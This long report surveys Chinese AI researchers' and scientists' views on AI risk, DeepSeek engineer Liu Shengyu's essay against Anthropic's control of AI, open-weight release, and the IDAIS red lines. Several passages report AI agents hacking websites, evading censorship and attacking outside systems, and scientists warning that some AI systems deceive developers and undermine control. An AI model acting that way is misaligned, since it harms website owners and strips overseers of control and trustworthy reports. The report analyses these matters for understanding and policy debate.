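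The same researchers had many practical safety problems. One developer told Colville that the main difficulty in training his company's agents was stopping them from hacking websites. His team and others had been working on such problems for months before the internet regulator issued guidance on agents, while their companies pushed to release agents quickly. Colville himself saw a small example when an agent he was testing in Tencent's WeChat app began trying to get past China's internet censorship to find information.

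An agent that breaks into websites against its developers' wishes is a minor case of the problem Amodei described in September, when he wrote about OpenAI's agents attacking outside computer systems. The Chinese developer and Amodei disagree mainly about how far to extrapolate from such behavior. The developer treated it as an engineering fault to fix before release, while Amodei saw it as a warning about what more capable agents would do.

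Other visitors also found that the labs did safety work, but that its scope was narrow. White wrote that most major labs employed safety researchers, who concentrated on content moderation, legal compliance and preventing misuse. Discussing the strict controls that banking and medicine require, Ant Group's head of model safety, Wang Weiqiang, told the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Ant's affiliate Alibaba, that "we govern through development, and develop through governance". In July Graylin found that labs still treated safety mostly as following government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some Chinese safety institutions were paying it more attention.

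Colville gathered from private conversations that some people worried about a model as powerful as Mythos falling into the wrong hands. He could not find out whether Chinese labs would release the weights of such a model.

### DeepSeek in private and on stage

The visitor who met DeepSeek's heads of data and infrastructure in June posted short notes on the conversation and later deleted them. According to the notes, the two managers "were not at all concerned" about a hostile takeover by AI and kept returning to job loss as their main concern. The visitor added that job loss was already high among young people in China. The managers were content for the time being to stay about six months behind American companies. When asked, they said DeepSeek did not do red teaming, which means attacking one's own models to find weaknesses. That answer is weak evidence about the company's practice, because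 neither manager's title covered safety testing and the notes paraphrase what they said.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had been much less relaxed in public. On November 7, 2025, he took the founder Liang Wenfeng's place on a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a government event. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) gives the fullest English version of his remarks. Chen divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each:

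- For the next three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon", and companies should spread the technology widely.

- In five to ten years, AI would start to replace some workers. Companies should then act as "whistle-blowers" and tell the public which jobs and skills were at risk.

- In ten to twenty years, AI might do most human work and shake the social order. Companies would have to become "guardians", who keep people safe and help rebuild society.

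Chen rejected the reassuring comparison between AI and earlier industrial revolutions. He argued that past inventions were tools that people directed, while AI could become an independent intelligence that surpasses ours, so it might not create enough new jobs to replace the ones it took. Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025) reported that he was very optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about what it could do to society.

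Chen, a researcher at China's most admired lab, made long-range predictions about society in front of officials and asked companies to take responsibility for the outcome. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (2025) that he was also touching on a subject Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. Chinese lab researchers usually keep quiet about such things, so Chen is a clear exception. But he shares his colleagues' main worry. Almost everything he said concerned work and social order. He thought AI might surpass human intelligence, but he did not describe people losing the ability to stop it.

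### Why most of them say so little about society

Lambert found that few Chinese researchers had developed opinions on the economics or long-term social risks of AI, and fewer wanted to influence them. When he raised such questions, they seemed confused, as if he had made a "category error", since their job was to build the best model. One cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run America.

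Lambert at first attributed this to the researchers' "extreme humility", saying they did not want to comment on issues they knew little about. On May 7 he removed the passage and added a note saying he had been wrong to attribute it to humility alone. In the revised version, he says they grew up in a system that discourages debate about how to organize society.

Wang thought Lambert had observed the researchers accurately, but called the explanation based on temperament "culturally essentialist". In Wang's view, every society decides who gets to define the future before anyone builds it, and that role falls to the industry in Silicon Valley and to the state in China. Wang argued that Chinese companies therefore understand, without being told, that they should leave questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of life to the state and the academic institutions it funds.

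Xu reached a similar view by considering the researchers' incentives. The researchers told the group that AI should be safe and that their government should and could make sure of it. Ordinary researchers in China can't go on podcasts or lobby Congress as American researchers with strong opinions can, and they have no similar outlets, so Xu saw little reason for them to spend time on the subject.

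This division of labor is plausible, but it does not fit all the evidence. If unemployment were a question for the state alone, researchers would be expected to avoid it, but it was the social problem they raised most readily. Chen even said companies have a public duty to warn about it. Perhaps researchers can voice a worry as long as they leave the policy to others.

Researchers' caution around foreigners probably also explains some of the silence. Wang suspected that "I want AI to replace myself" was partly a safe thing to say to Westerners who might write it down, since it fits the state's plans for automation. Colville said the conference rooms were the wrong place for sensitive questions, and only learned how the internet regulator was treating the labs in a late-night conversation. The South China Morning Post reported that an employee at a Shanghai institute reminded foreign guests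 more than once that a decorative map of the AI industry was art, not an official statement.

But caution is a poor explanation for the silence about loss of control, which is a politically safer subject than unemployment. Graylin and colleagues recount that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain safe and controllable in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July. Moonshot's technicians may be sincere when they say that their models are too weak to take over anything and that they have more urgent problems.

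The visitors may also have been comparing different kinds of people. Many of the Chinese researchers they met were students, while the Americans they had in mind were well-known figures who often give interviews. Lambert told Shao that the American students he works with also see their role as making the model better. A reader also corrected his claim that China had no equivalent of the big American AI podcasts, recommending the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun.

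An anonymous reader of Interconnects, who claimed to work at one of the labs Lambert had named, responded that rivalry between Chinese labs was real. Lambert may have missed it, the reader said, because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". The reader also doubted that the engineering culture Lambert admired would be enough to build superintelligence. The reader said that would take people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", who could think about society, politics and morality as well as science. In practice, the reader wrote, an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm these broader perspectives. Nobody can confirm who wrote this, but it is the kind of opinion the visitors had found missing.

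## Lab researchers and founders who object to American control of advanced AI

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about his job, the future of society and his distrust of Anthropic. He fears that a few American companies will control the strongest AI, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that the Chinese Communist Party will. Liu's remedy is to build strong models, make them cheap and release their weights.

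This argument is about who owns AI. Someone can accept it and still think that advanced AI or the Chinese government is dangerous. Parts of it had circulated among Chinese engineers since Amodei's first essay on export controls in January 2025, but Liu put it more bluntly than anyone at a leading Chinese lab had before.

### Liu Shengyu's two futures

Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. One kernel can run several times faster than another that does the same calculation, as DoNews' *"I Hope the One Who Overthrows Me Is Myself"* explains, so good ones matter a great deal to a company short of chips. Liu captained Peking University's supercomputing team and joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He had turned down doctoral places at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, partly for financial reasons, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek Engineer's Post Sparks Debate*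 (2026).

The DeepSeek engineer who wrote the main attention kernel for the company's V4.1 model published a post just after midnight on September 14, a few days after the model's release. The kernel is code for attention, the step in which a model determines which parts of a text relate to one another. The post's title translates as "I Have No Choice but to Bury My Talent in Yesterday". *DeepSeek Core Engineer's Essay Goes Viral*, by Long, reprints the Chinese text, most of which is about losing a craft.

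Liu wrote that within a year, AI had gone from looking up documents and finding bugs for him to improving kernels by itself. It could read the lowest-level code that runs on a chip and measure how long each instruction stalled. He expected it to write kernels as well as he did or better in another six to twelve months. A footnote credits a neighboring part of the V4.1 code to his colleagues "and their AI agents".

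Liu's fast kernels speed up the training of the models that will replace him, so doing his job well means losing it sooner. When he asked himself why he kept going, part of his answer was that he enjoys the work. A faster kernel thrills him the way a new record thrills a video game speedrunner, and he is proud when his code beats the chipmaker's own. The more important reason, he said, was that other companies' models would improve and replace him even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, and if somebody had to overthrow him, he wanted to do it himself.

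Amodei reasons similarly when he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Both men believe they are in a race that would continue if they left it, though Liu was talking about his career and Amodei about the balance of power between countries.

Liu did not expect to be unemployed. He thought he would become a "mecha pilot", directing AI agents that write the kernels. He compared this to a skilled knitter using a knitting machine. Her twenty years of experience help her use the machine well, so she still works faster than her neighbors, but she no longer spends quiet afternoons knitting by the window. He also worried that students would let AI do their programming assignments and never learn to design a system. He wrote that a poor engineer with AI can produce bad code several times faster than before.

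Only at the end did he turn to politics. He thought AI might push society toward one of two extremes:

- Communism, in which AI greatly increases production and people live markedly better. In the version that Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liu breaks off here because he is worried about the censors.

- *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. In this future a few technology companies control most resources, a tiny minority has the most advanced AI, and everyone else makes do with feeble versions. People need the strongest AI to rise in society, so those who start without it stay at the bottom.

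Liu then asked readers which future they would get if Anthropic had the world's most advanced AI forever, and left them to guess. He believed companies should supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because its open models might pull the world back a little from the second future.

The argument has a gap. A company can keep a model's weights private and still sell access widely and cheaply, so private models don't by themselves lead to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*. But the company still chooses its customers. Liu already faced an American company deciding who may use the best AI, because Anthropic's ownership ban excludes his employer.

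He did not explain why he distrusted Anthropic more than OpenAI, and his reasoning about the two futures applies equally to both companies. Others have offered two plausible explanations. Irene Zhang suggests that he was responding to Amodei's sweeping accusations against the Chinese system. The commentary site Guancha, in an article NetEase carried as *DeepSeek Kernel Lead's Essay Sets the Internet Alight* (2026), connected the post to an Anthropic report that had criticized DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

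### The Hitler comparison and the response in China

Liu wrote that, to put it dramatically, Anthropic getting the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He replaced one character each in "Hitler" and "atomic bomb" with an asterisk, presumably to get past automatic filters.

Irene Zhang called it "obviously abhorrent" to compare anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity to Hitler, let alone someone like Amodei, whose mother is Jewish. She added that Liu probably saw the comparison as a fair rebuke. Amodei had made his own nuclear comparison in January, about selling H200 chips to China.

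Comparing Anthropic to Hitler also fits Liu's own argument badly. His second future could come about even if no one meant harm, through ordinary companies charging high prices and keeping their best models to themselves. To justify the comparison, he would have to show that Anthropic intends to conquer or destroy, and nothing in the post supports that.

Liu's post reached the top of the most-discussed list on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers. Irene Zhang found overwhelmingly supportive comments there, on the social network Xiaohongshu and under the post itself. Commenters praised DeepSeek's commitment to sharing AI and dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

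She concluded that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI people was starting to see only anti-Chinese ideology behind the Americans' views. In her account, these technologists grew up believing that they and their American counterparts shared utopian hopes for technology and a practical interest in business. They were now finding out that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

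The two sides' failure to understand each other makes this worse. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, Irene Zhang explained Amodei's case for democratic dominance in AI to a Chinese acquaintance who works closely with researchers. The acquaintance was baffled and asked whether that was really the whole argument.

Comments under a viral post are a poor sample of what researchers think, because DeepSeek's supporters had more reason to comment. The researchers who met Western visitors that spring admired Anthropic's work and used its model every day. They may have been polite to their guests, or opinion may have hardened over the summer. Researchers could also resent Anthropic while admiring Claude.

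Chinese media were sympathetic to the post but often softened or omitted its comparison to Hitler. *Huxiu*, *36Kr* and the state-owned *Yicai* all covered it favorably, according to Irene Zhang. *DeepSeek's Kernel Lead* (2026), an article on the portal Phoenix, paraphrased the passage without naming Anthropic or Hitler, saying that a closed company monopolizing the best AI would be as serious as "extremist forces" obtaining weapons before the Allies. Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek Engineer Liu Shengyu's Essay Sparks Debate*, named Anthropic but left out the comparison. In South Korea, Park (2026) put the comparison in the headline, *DeepSeek Developer Likens Anthropic Control of AI to Hitler Getting the Bomb First*, and reported more than 100,000 views in two days.

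Commentators also read their own concerns into the post. DoNews presented it as an attack on the call by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for a slowdown, though Liu had not mentioned one. In DoNews's view, a slowdown protects the leaders and is suicide for those chasing them. In Taiwan, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek engineer's warning suggests AI may reshape, not simply eliminate, technical work* (2026) treated the post as a story about employment.

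Liu thought readers had missed the point. In a note published on the evening of September 15, he said he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, not to stress DeepSeek's openness or Anthropic's unpopularity. He said the views were his own, but repeated his belief in open and affordable AI. According to Irene Zhang, DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down. It was still online on September 18.

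DeepSeek's silence is hard to interpret. As DoNews pointed out, Liu's ideals match the company's business, which competes with closed, expensive American models by offering open, cheap ones. DeepSeek could benefit from the post without having to defend the comparison.

### Lost respect in 2025

Chinese engineers' resentment of Amodei goes back at least to his January 2025 essay. *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions to it for Geopolitechs, whose writer, a policy specialist, belonged to several WeChat groups of leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many members thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts, and they found the essay small-minded. One wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another complained that Amodei, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang had all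 called for restrictions on China, and that the idealistic pursuit of AI was over.

One engineer in these circles, whom Geopolitechs does not name, wrote a full rebuttal that others shared widely. He agreed with Amodei on more points than the rebuttal's reception suggests. He wrote that DeepSeek's success was no miracle, because by 2024 or 2025 any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached that level by following known methods. In his view, DeepSeek had used existing techniques extremely well but had not invented a new kind of AI.

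He concluded from this, contrary to Amodei, that if DeepSeek's methods were mostly public, others could follow and export controls could only delay them. He thought DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, without any data from OpenAI. He expected AI to spread as energy, semiconductors and cloud computing had, and thought one country could not block it as it might block nuclear weapons. In his view, the United States would not monopolize AI, and China, Europe, Japan and India would all take part.

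The engineer conceded that controls would make advanced chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs. But Amodei mostly wanted delay, and the engineer did not explain why a temporary lead could not become a lasting one. He assumed it could not when he compared AI with energy and cloud computing, industries in which a country that starts a few years late can still catch up.

His position also conflicts with Liu's. If nobody can stop AI from spreading, no American company can keep the most advanced AI to itself forever, and Liu has much less to fear. Liu's worry makes sense only if the spread of AI depends on people deciding to share it.

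GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, an essay from the same period, reported that many Chinese practitioners had publicly said they had lost basic respect for Anthropic and for Amodei personally. The writer compared the effect of Amodei's essay to a declaration of war. The disappointment was greater because Anthropic had a considerable following among Chinese developers. GenAI Assembling's essay names none of these practitioners and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the feeling was.

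The writer accused Amodei of contradicting himself by suggesting that DeepSeek had smuggled chips while insisting that the controls worked. Amodei answered that smuggling could not supply millions of chips. The writer also charged that Amodei had a business reason to belittle R1. Anthropic sold access to some of the most expensive models on the market and had not yet released a reasoning model, while DeepSeek had just released one at a fraction of the price. Amodei may have had that motive, but it would not make his forecast about chips wrong.

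### Yao Shunyu leaves Anthropic

Anthropic also lost at least one researcher over its statements about China. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined the company in October 2024 and helped with the research behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released a few months later. He left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. Another AI researcher with the same name left OpenAI at about that time and later joined Tencent.

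Yao (2025) wrote in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that about 40 percent of his reason for leaving Anthropic was his strong disagreement with its "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He probably meant the announcement of the ownership ban that September. He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the label. He wrote that the other 60 percent was more complicated, and that he could not discuss most of it because it involved internal information.

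China policy was an important reason for his departure, but by his own estimate it was not the larger part, and his other reasons are not publicly known. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to begin a career in AI, and he moved to another lab owned by an American company. He objected to how Anthropic described China, but nothing in his complaint suggests that he shares Liu's belief that American companies should not control the strongest AI.

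If he was right about his former colleagues, Chinese readers who assume everyone at Anthropic shares Amodei's views are making the same mistake they accuse Amodei of making about China.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for open release

Liu's hopes depend on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who decides whether the company keeps releasing its models openly. Liang rarely speaks in public. He gave his fullest account of open release in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, when few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek.

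He argued then that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing fast, and that others were catching up with OpenAI even though it kept its models closed. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning, and that the company lost little by publishing the team's findings. Openness also helps a company attract good people, in his view, because engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He described openness as more a cultural choice than a commercial one. He also thought that everyone should be able to afford AI. A year earlier, he had told the same outlet that he did not want a few people and companies to monopolize the technology.

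Liang was already saying in 2024 that DeepSeek's main obstacle was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. But he also blamed Chinese technology companies, which in his view had for decades waited for others to invent things and then made money from applying them. He wanted China to contribute original work, and open release was one way of doing that.

In late July 2026, somebody leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyzed the minutes. By then Liang was much more powerful than he had been two years earlier, and richer than either Amodei or Altman. He reportedly paused a funding round in response to the leak, which suggests that he had not meant his remarks to be public. But he was also trying to raise money, so he had reasons to sound confident.

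The minutes show how a company can give away its models and still earn money. Anyone can run DeepSeek's models without paying the company, but many businesses would rather pay it to run the models for them. Liang expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026. He had so little interest in consumers that DeepSeek had once considered shutting down its chatbot.

Liang seemed to assume that future AI systems, including AGI, would be open. He expected the United States to stay ahead in capability for now, while China became the world's "token factory". (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which AI companies sell their models' output.) He expected Chinese companies to push down the price of AI as they had done with manufactured goods.

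He also predicted that American control of chips would weaken and eventually end. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". It was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese chip industry. If "noncompliant" refers to American export rules, his remark supports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs get around the controls. It also suggests that DeepSeek still prefers the chips that those rules bar it from buying.

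Liang's and Liu's reasons only partly overlap. Both want AI to be cheap and open, but Liang spoke to the investors mostly about research, revenue and China's place in the industry. The possible dangers of AGI did not come up during the four hours, according to ChinaTalk.

### Whether open release prevents concentration

Once people have downloaded a model with open weights, nobody, including its developer and the developer's government, can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's letter. A foreign company that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines does not depend on the goodwill of DeepSeek or Beijing. But open weights also make it harder to stop people from misusing a model.

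Some large American companies value this independence too. The Guancha article, citing *The Information*, reported that Nvidia used outside commercial models only for minor work and had moved its most sensitive tasks to private systems built on its own open models. Northrop Grumman, which makes weapons for the US military, ran only open models for its core research, on computers cut off from outside networks. Both companies were reacting to Anthropic's practice of keeping customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, or up to two years after a safety alert. Open models protected them from an AI company's control, as Liu would predict, though large chip and weapons companies were hardly the people he wanted to protect from a future like *Cyberpunk 2077*.

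Ordinary people cannot run the largest open models themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 18 of them. Even a model with 1 trillion parameters needs at least 7. A university or a large hospital could afford this, but very few households could.

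Most people would therefore have to pay someone else to run an open model for them. Open release still helps, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price, and a customer refused by one can go to another. It breaks the developer's monopoly over its model but does not weaken the owners of the chips. If Liang's token factory succeeds, a few Chinese cloud companies could become as hard to avoid as the American ones Liu distrusts. Releasing weights also does not free Chinese labs from the American government's control, because that government restricts chips.

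Not all Chinese companies have followed DeepSeek. Alibaba became famous for its open Qwen models, but in September 2025 it kept private the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, with more than 1 trillion parameters. ByteDance also kept the weights of its main Doubao models private. Both companies have large cloud businesses and earn money when customers use their models on the companies' servers. DeepSeek cannot take back the weights of V4.1, but it could keep those of its next model private, and an investor who wants a return may one day ask it to.

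Liu also says little about the Chinese state in this argument. Advocates of containment fear that Beijing could use a strong Chinese model for repression whether or not the weights are public, and being able to download the same model gives a Chinese citizen little protection from the police. But Liu's worry points to a problem in the case for containment. Anthropic says that responsibility for the most powerful AI should rest with elected governments, but companies build and own it, and a policy that holds back foreign rivals leaves those companies with less competition. Amodei relies on voters, courts and the press to prevent abuse, though people in China and most other countries have no vote in American elections.

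How much open release can achieve depends mainly on how far open models lag behind the best private ones. DeepSeek's managers were content to stay about six months behind the Americans, and Liang expected the American advantage to continue. If both hold, the most advanced AI would remain private and American, and everyone else would get models nearly as good a little later. That may be enough to prevent Liu's second future if AI improves at a steady pace. But if AI systems speed up their own development as much as Amodei expects, six months could be a very large gap that cheap open models would do little to close.

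## Chinese scientists who fear loss of control and want cooperation

In July 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had suddenly found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that he was not sure they could live with it. If people did nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which profiles Yao and several colleagues who share his concern.

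Andrew Yao worries that nobody will be able to control the strongest AI, whereas Liu Shengyu worries that the wrong company will control it. On the risk of losing control, some of China's most senior scientists are closer to Amodei than to the Moonshot technicians who called safety research overrated. But Amodei wants to keep China well behind and negotiate from that position. These scientists want American and Chinese researchers to work on safety together now, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm people in every country, whoever built it.

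### Different accounts of the danger

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. In the Shanghai speech, Yao said that destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people, so he fears misuse as well as loss of control. He also expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people.

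Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He thinks today's AI is dangerous partly because people overestimate it. In his view, it processes information without understanding anything, and people easily lose control once they let it make decisions. His institute sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He concluded that AI, which he calls a mirror, picks up harmful behavior from human data. He has also said that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, so he wants people to treat animals better and set AI a better example.

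Zeng argues that it may never be possible to build a completely safe AI. He cites Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that some mathematical questions have no proof or general method of solution. These results mean that no single procedure can predict the behavior of every possible program. But they don't rule out a proof about one carefully designed program, so they support Zeng's conclusion less strongly than he suggests. His practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful, doesn't depend on them.

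Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mainly on Chinese-language sources to describe three other scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen. Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-supported nonprofit research organization. He wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain and that humanity might merge into something more magnificent, though it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the security risks of AGI. He has kept to his forecast that AGI will arrive in about 2045, almost two decades later than Amodei predicts.

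In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Two years later he told an interviewer that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was a stronger shield. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, so it is unclear whether he would back another one. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, but Logogram points out that his academy has produced little safety research.

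Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, believes that people have already lost control of AI. He said in 2022 that neural networks were hard to control even while their intelligence was rudimentary, although researchers had once expected to lose control only when machines became as intelligent as humans. He wants a new generation of AI that combines data with explicit knowledge and is easier to explain and control. He also thinks that an intelligent machine needs some freedom, so complete obedience is impossible. At least until 2022, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and worried more about fraud and biased algorithms. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems.

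Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, focuses on why institutions fail to keep up with AI. He gives three reasons: the risks are very uncertain, technology changes faster than rules, and rivalry prevents the leading countries from designing safeguards together. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and their co-authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Within China, Xue favors rules that officials write quickly and correct later, with heavy punishment only where there is clear danger to the public.

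Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. His position is clearest in the joint statements he has signed. In one, he and the other signatories asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed research center. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at the online retailer JD.com. Zhou often says that work on safety is falling behind work on capabilities, and he has proposed a rule for how the two should relate.

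Zhou uses the term "AI-45° Law" for a model's capability and safety growing at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a model that develops this way from zero follows a 45-degree line. A model below the line is more capable than it is safe. Logogram notes that shortly before Zhou introduced the idea, METR, the American testing institute, had published a similar graph with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other.

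To get a model that has fallen below the line back up to it, a developer has to raise safety faster than capability for a while, because equal gains leave the gap unchanged. For example, a model that scores 60 for capability and 40 for safety would still have a 20-point gap after gaining 10 points on each. The developer could move people and chips into safety work, or hold back the next increase in capability until safety catches up. Taken literally, the principle means that a developer far behind on safety should slow down, though not stop.

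The capability and safety axes have no common unit. Developers can measure how many programming tasks a model completes, but there is no agreed meaning for a safety score of 60, and a company could choose tests that place its model on the graph's line. The graph also doesn't specify who should step in when a model falls below that line.

A paper on Zhou's principle sorts safety methods into three layers. Developers first train a model to behave roughly as they want, then add ways for people to inspect and correct it, and finally have the model reflect on its own conduct and values. Logogram found some of the sorting questionable and saw no detailed plan for making AGI safe. SafeWork-R1, a model from Zhou's lab that was supposed to have safety designed in from the start, came out of a fairly standard training process. But Zhou has put resources into safety, and his lab does some of China's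 best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### Red lines and how to check them

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2023, provide the clearest record of what Chinese and Western scientists agree on. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

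The table shows which of the seven scientists signed each statement. The names for the first four statements come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and those for the London statement come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories among the seven |
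|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan |
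| London, 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |

Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on its list of signatories, although two researchers from his lab are.

In Beijing the scientists agreed on five red lines, which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should copy itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
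- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

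The other rules depend on the rule on deception, because a model that can fool its testers can hide its other dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems. Whether that attack broke the cyberattack rule depends on how much harm the agents were able to do.

To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits. They also proposed an international audit of each country's rules, and access to global markets for countries that met the standard. So these scientists would accept excluding any country with inadequate rules, including the United States. American chip controls, by contrast, apply to China as a country, regardless of how careful a Chinese lab is.

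In Venice, the scientists turned to how countries could trust each other's promises. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks developers of models above certain capability levels to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. This is stricter than Zhou's principle, because a developer that cannot make the case may have to stop.

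The signatories also called for research into verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about safety or about its large training runs without learning its secrets. They listed independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They compared this with earlier agreements in which trusted verification methods had allowed rival states to make commitments. In 2024 the methods for AI still needed to be developed, and governments could not yet rely on them.

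The Shanghai signatories went further, writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the verification, and systems that developers make safe from the start. The London signatories shifted the emphasis to people who misuse AI. They expected that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They saw this as a warning about biological misuse and, later, loss of control.

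Americans who favor a hard line on competition signed some of the same statements. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, signed in Shanghai, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Signatories from Chinese companies include Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, who signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba appears on the first four lists of signatories, so the statements are little evidence of views at those companies.

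The cooperation continued in July 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on safety research and principles. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on its steering committee with Bengio, Russell and Chris Meserole. Meserole represents the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The report's principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt a running system.

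### Xue and Zeng address the US Capitol

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. At least two of the seven scientists, Zeng and Xue, signed it, according to Zeng. He explained that he knew of no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so. The proposed ban is stricter than the Beijing red lines, which would let a developer build very capable AI if it could show that the system would stay within the limits.

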